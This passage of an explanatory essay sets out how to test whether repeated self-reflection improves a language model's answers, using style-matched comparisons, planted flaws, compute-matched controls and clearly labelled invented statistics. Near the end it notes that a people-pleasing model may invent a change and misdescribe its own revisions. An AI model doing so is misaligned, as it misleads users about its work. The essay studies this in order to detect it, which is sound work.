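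Confident wording also affects people. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that in every language tested, people relied on strongly worded answers often enough to run a high risk of accepting wrong ones. Annotators comparing model-written answers in the *PRIMEAPE* experiment chose the longer one about 60 per cent of the time, even though they had to write a reason for each judgement. Some of those longer answers were surely better, so the figure doesn't measure how much length itself swayed them.

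### A test for open-ended questions

Suppose a researcher has a model answer 100 unrelated conceptual questions and then reflect on each answer for five rounds. To test whether repeating the request adds anything, judges compare the text from round one with the text from round five. Comparing the first answer with round one would test a single reflection. The judges include people and other developers' models. They see each pair unlabeled and in both orders, and they may call a tie.

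The researcher also needs a list of what each text claims. Helpers who don't know which round a text comes from write down its claims, reasons and degrees of confidence in plain words. Someone else compares the lists and marks each item as new, changed, kept or dropped. This prevents a paraphrase from being counted as a new idea, and it reveals losses that a reader could miss in the prose. The helpers should record arguments the text only hints at separately from those it states. The lists don't show whether a new reason is any good, so the test also needs judges.

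To keep style from deciding the result, a person or another model rewrites round one in the style of round five before the judges see it. If the judges preferred round five for its solemn tone, that preference should disappear. The rewriter might accidentally repair or damage the argument, so the helpers list the claims again and discard any pair whose claims have changed. Words such as "perhaps" and "certainly" affect the tone but also express a degree of confidence, which the rewriter has to preserve.

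If round five is longer because it gives more reasons, the rewriter can match its length only by padding round one, which recent judges penalize. The researcher should therefore also rewrite round five in the plainer style of round one. If round five has better content, it should win both comparisons. Hiding the labels without this second rewrite would not be enough. Cooper and colleagues hid the source of each critique from the experts who rated it, but the style often made it obvious that a model had written it.

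To control for the extra computation in five rounds of reflection, the same model should also write several fresh answers to each question and pick the best, using as many tokens in total as the five rounds did. The five-round total should include the earlier text that the model rereads in each round. If the best fresh answer is as good as the one from round five, the test hasn't shown that reflection helps more than spending the same computation on fresh answers.

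When a question has no answer key, a researcher can plant a flaw in an answer and check whether the model finds it. She might insert this into a copy of the answer about the promise: "You have a duty only if the person you owe it to can release you. Your friend can no longer release you, so your duty to her is absolute." The passage sounds weighty, but its first sentence implies that you have no duty at all. The model then reflects on the altered copy and, separately, on the original. If it criticises the planted passage in 90 of 100 altered answers but also the corresponding passage in 85 of 100 originals, it has shown little ability to detect the flaw.

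A flaw planted in an argument to test whether a model notices it has to be subtle. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges noticed broken reasoning, and the 2026 judges overlooked no more than 10 per cent of cases beyond chance. But at least one of the flaws was easy to spot, because it made the price of a magazine depend on the number of unicorn horns in a fairy tale. Even a subtle planted flaw may be easier for a model to find than one it made itself, since the planted flaw need not be a kind the model tends to miss.

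As a last control, the researcher gives the model outside material after round two. For half of the questions, this is a relevant source, such as a published objection to the answer's main premise. For the other half, it is an irrelevant passage of the same length, because any new material will change the wording. If the relevant source improves the answers and reflection alone does not, then the answers could be improved, but the model could not do it by itself. Xu and colleagues saw this with the diabetic rats. An outside program that had the correct translation showed GPT-4 where the errors were and what kind they were, and GPT-4 then got the mice, their age and their recovery right in two rounds. If even the relevant source makes no difference, the test may be too insensitive to detect any improvement.

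The three views predict different results:

| Measure | Correction view | Rewriting view | Drift view |
|---|---|---|---|
| New reasons in later rounds | Some, and judges rate them well | Almost none | Few, or ones that would fit any topic |
| Preference for round five once style is matched | Above half | About half | Half or lower |
| Planted flaws | Later rounds find some that round one missed | Flaws survive in new words | Flaws survive, or the text leaves the subject |
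| Answers to unrelated questions | Stay distinct | Stay distinct | Grow alike |

### An invented result

Suppose the judges prefer round five on 80 of the 100 questions. After the rewriter matches the styles, they prefer it on only 52. These figures are invented, and for simplicity they leave out ties. The usual 95 per cent interval for a proportion p from n questions is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

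With p at 0.52 and n at 100, this gives 52 per cent plus or minus about 10 points, a range of 42 to 62. Since 50 is well inside that range, the remaining preference can't be distinguished from chance. The fall of 28 points is too large to be due to chance, so most of the original preference came from the way round five was written.

This result would not prove that the later rounds added nothing, because the true preference could be as high as 62 per cent. Narrowing the interval to two points either way would take about 2,400 questions. Having five judges read each pair would not be equivalent to asking 500 questions instead of 100, because their verdicts on the same pair are not independent. An average near 50 per cent could also mean that reflection improved half of the answers and spoiled the other half, which the lists of claims would help to reveal.

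If the judges had still preferred round five on 70 questions after the styles were matched, the interval would run from about 61 to 79 per cent, which would rule out chance. Of the original 30 points above an even split, 20 would remain, so the later rounds would probably have improved the content. The researcher would then check whether round five won mainly on questions where it had added or corrected a reason, and whether it also beat the fresh answers. If it did no better than the fresh answers, a user could get the same benefit by asking the question again.

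### What to do in a single conversation

A person with one question can't run this experiment, but after each round she can ask the model, "Which claim changed, and why? If none did, say so." Without the last sentence, a model that tends to please may invent a change. She should also check the reply against the two texts, since the model's account of its own revision can be wrong. In the exchange about the promise, an honest reply after the second reflection would have been that the model had dropped the doubt about secret promises for no reason.

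She can then ask the model what would refute the new claim. If the claim is that promises to the dead bind us because living people rely on having their own wishes kept, a good answer would describe a promise that still binds although nobody relies on it, perhaps one that a living friend has forgotten. She can then decide whether the claim survives that case. She can't easily test "the fabric of fidelity" this way, because it is hard to imagine what would refute it.

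A user who can't tell whether a revision is better or only sounds better can ask the model to reduce both versions to short lists of claims and reasons, check that the lists leave nothing out, and compare them. The user can also make opposite complaints about the same draft in separate conversations, to see whether the model would have agreed with any criticism.

She can stop when a round adds no new reason and corrects no old one. Wu and colleagues suggest stopping once the edits stay very small, which works for polishing an abstract but not for improving an argument. Before she stops, she could ask once for the weakest step in the argument, since the prompt "reflect more deeply" may have been the problem. She also doesn't have to keep the last version. In the exchange about the promise, she would do better to go back to the first reflection.
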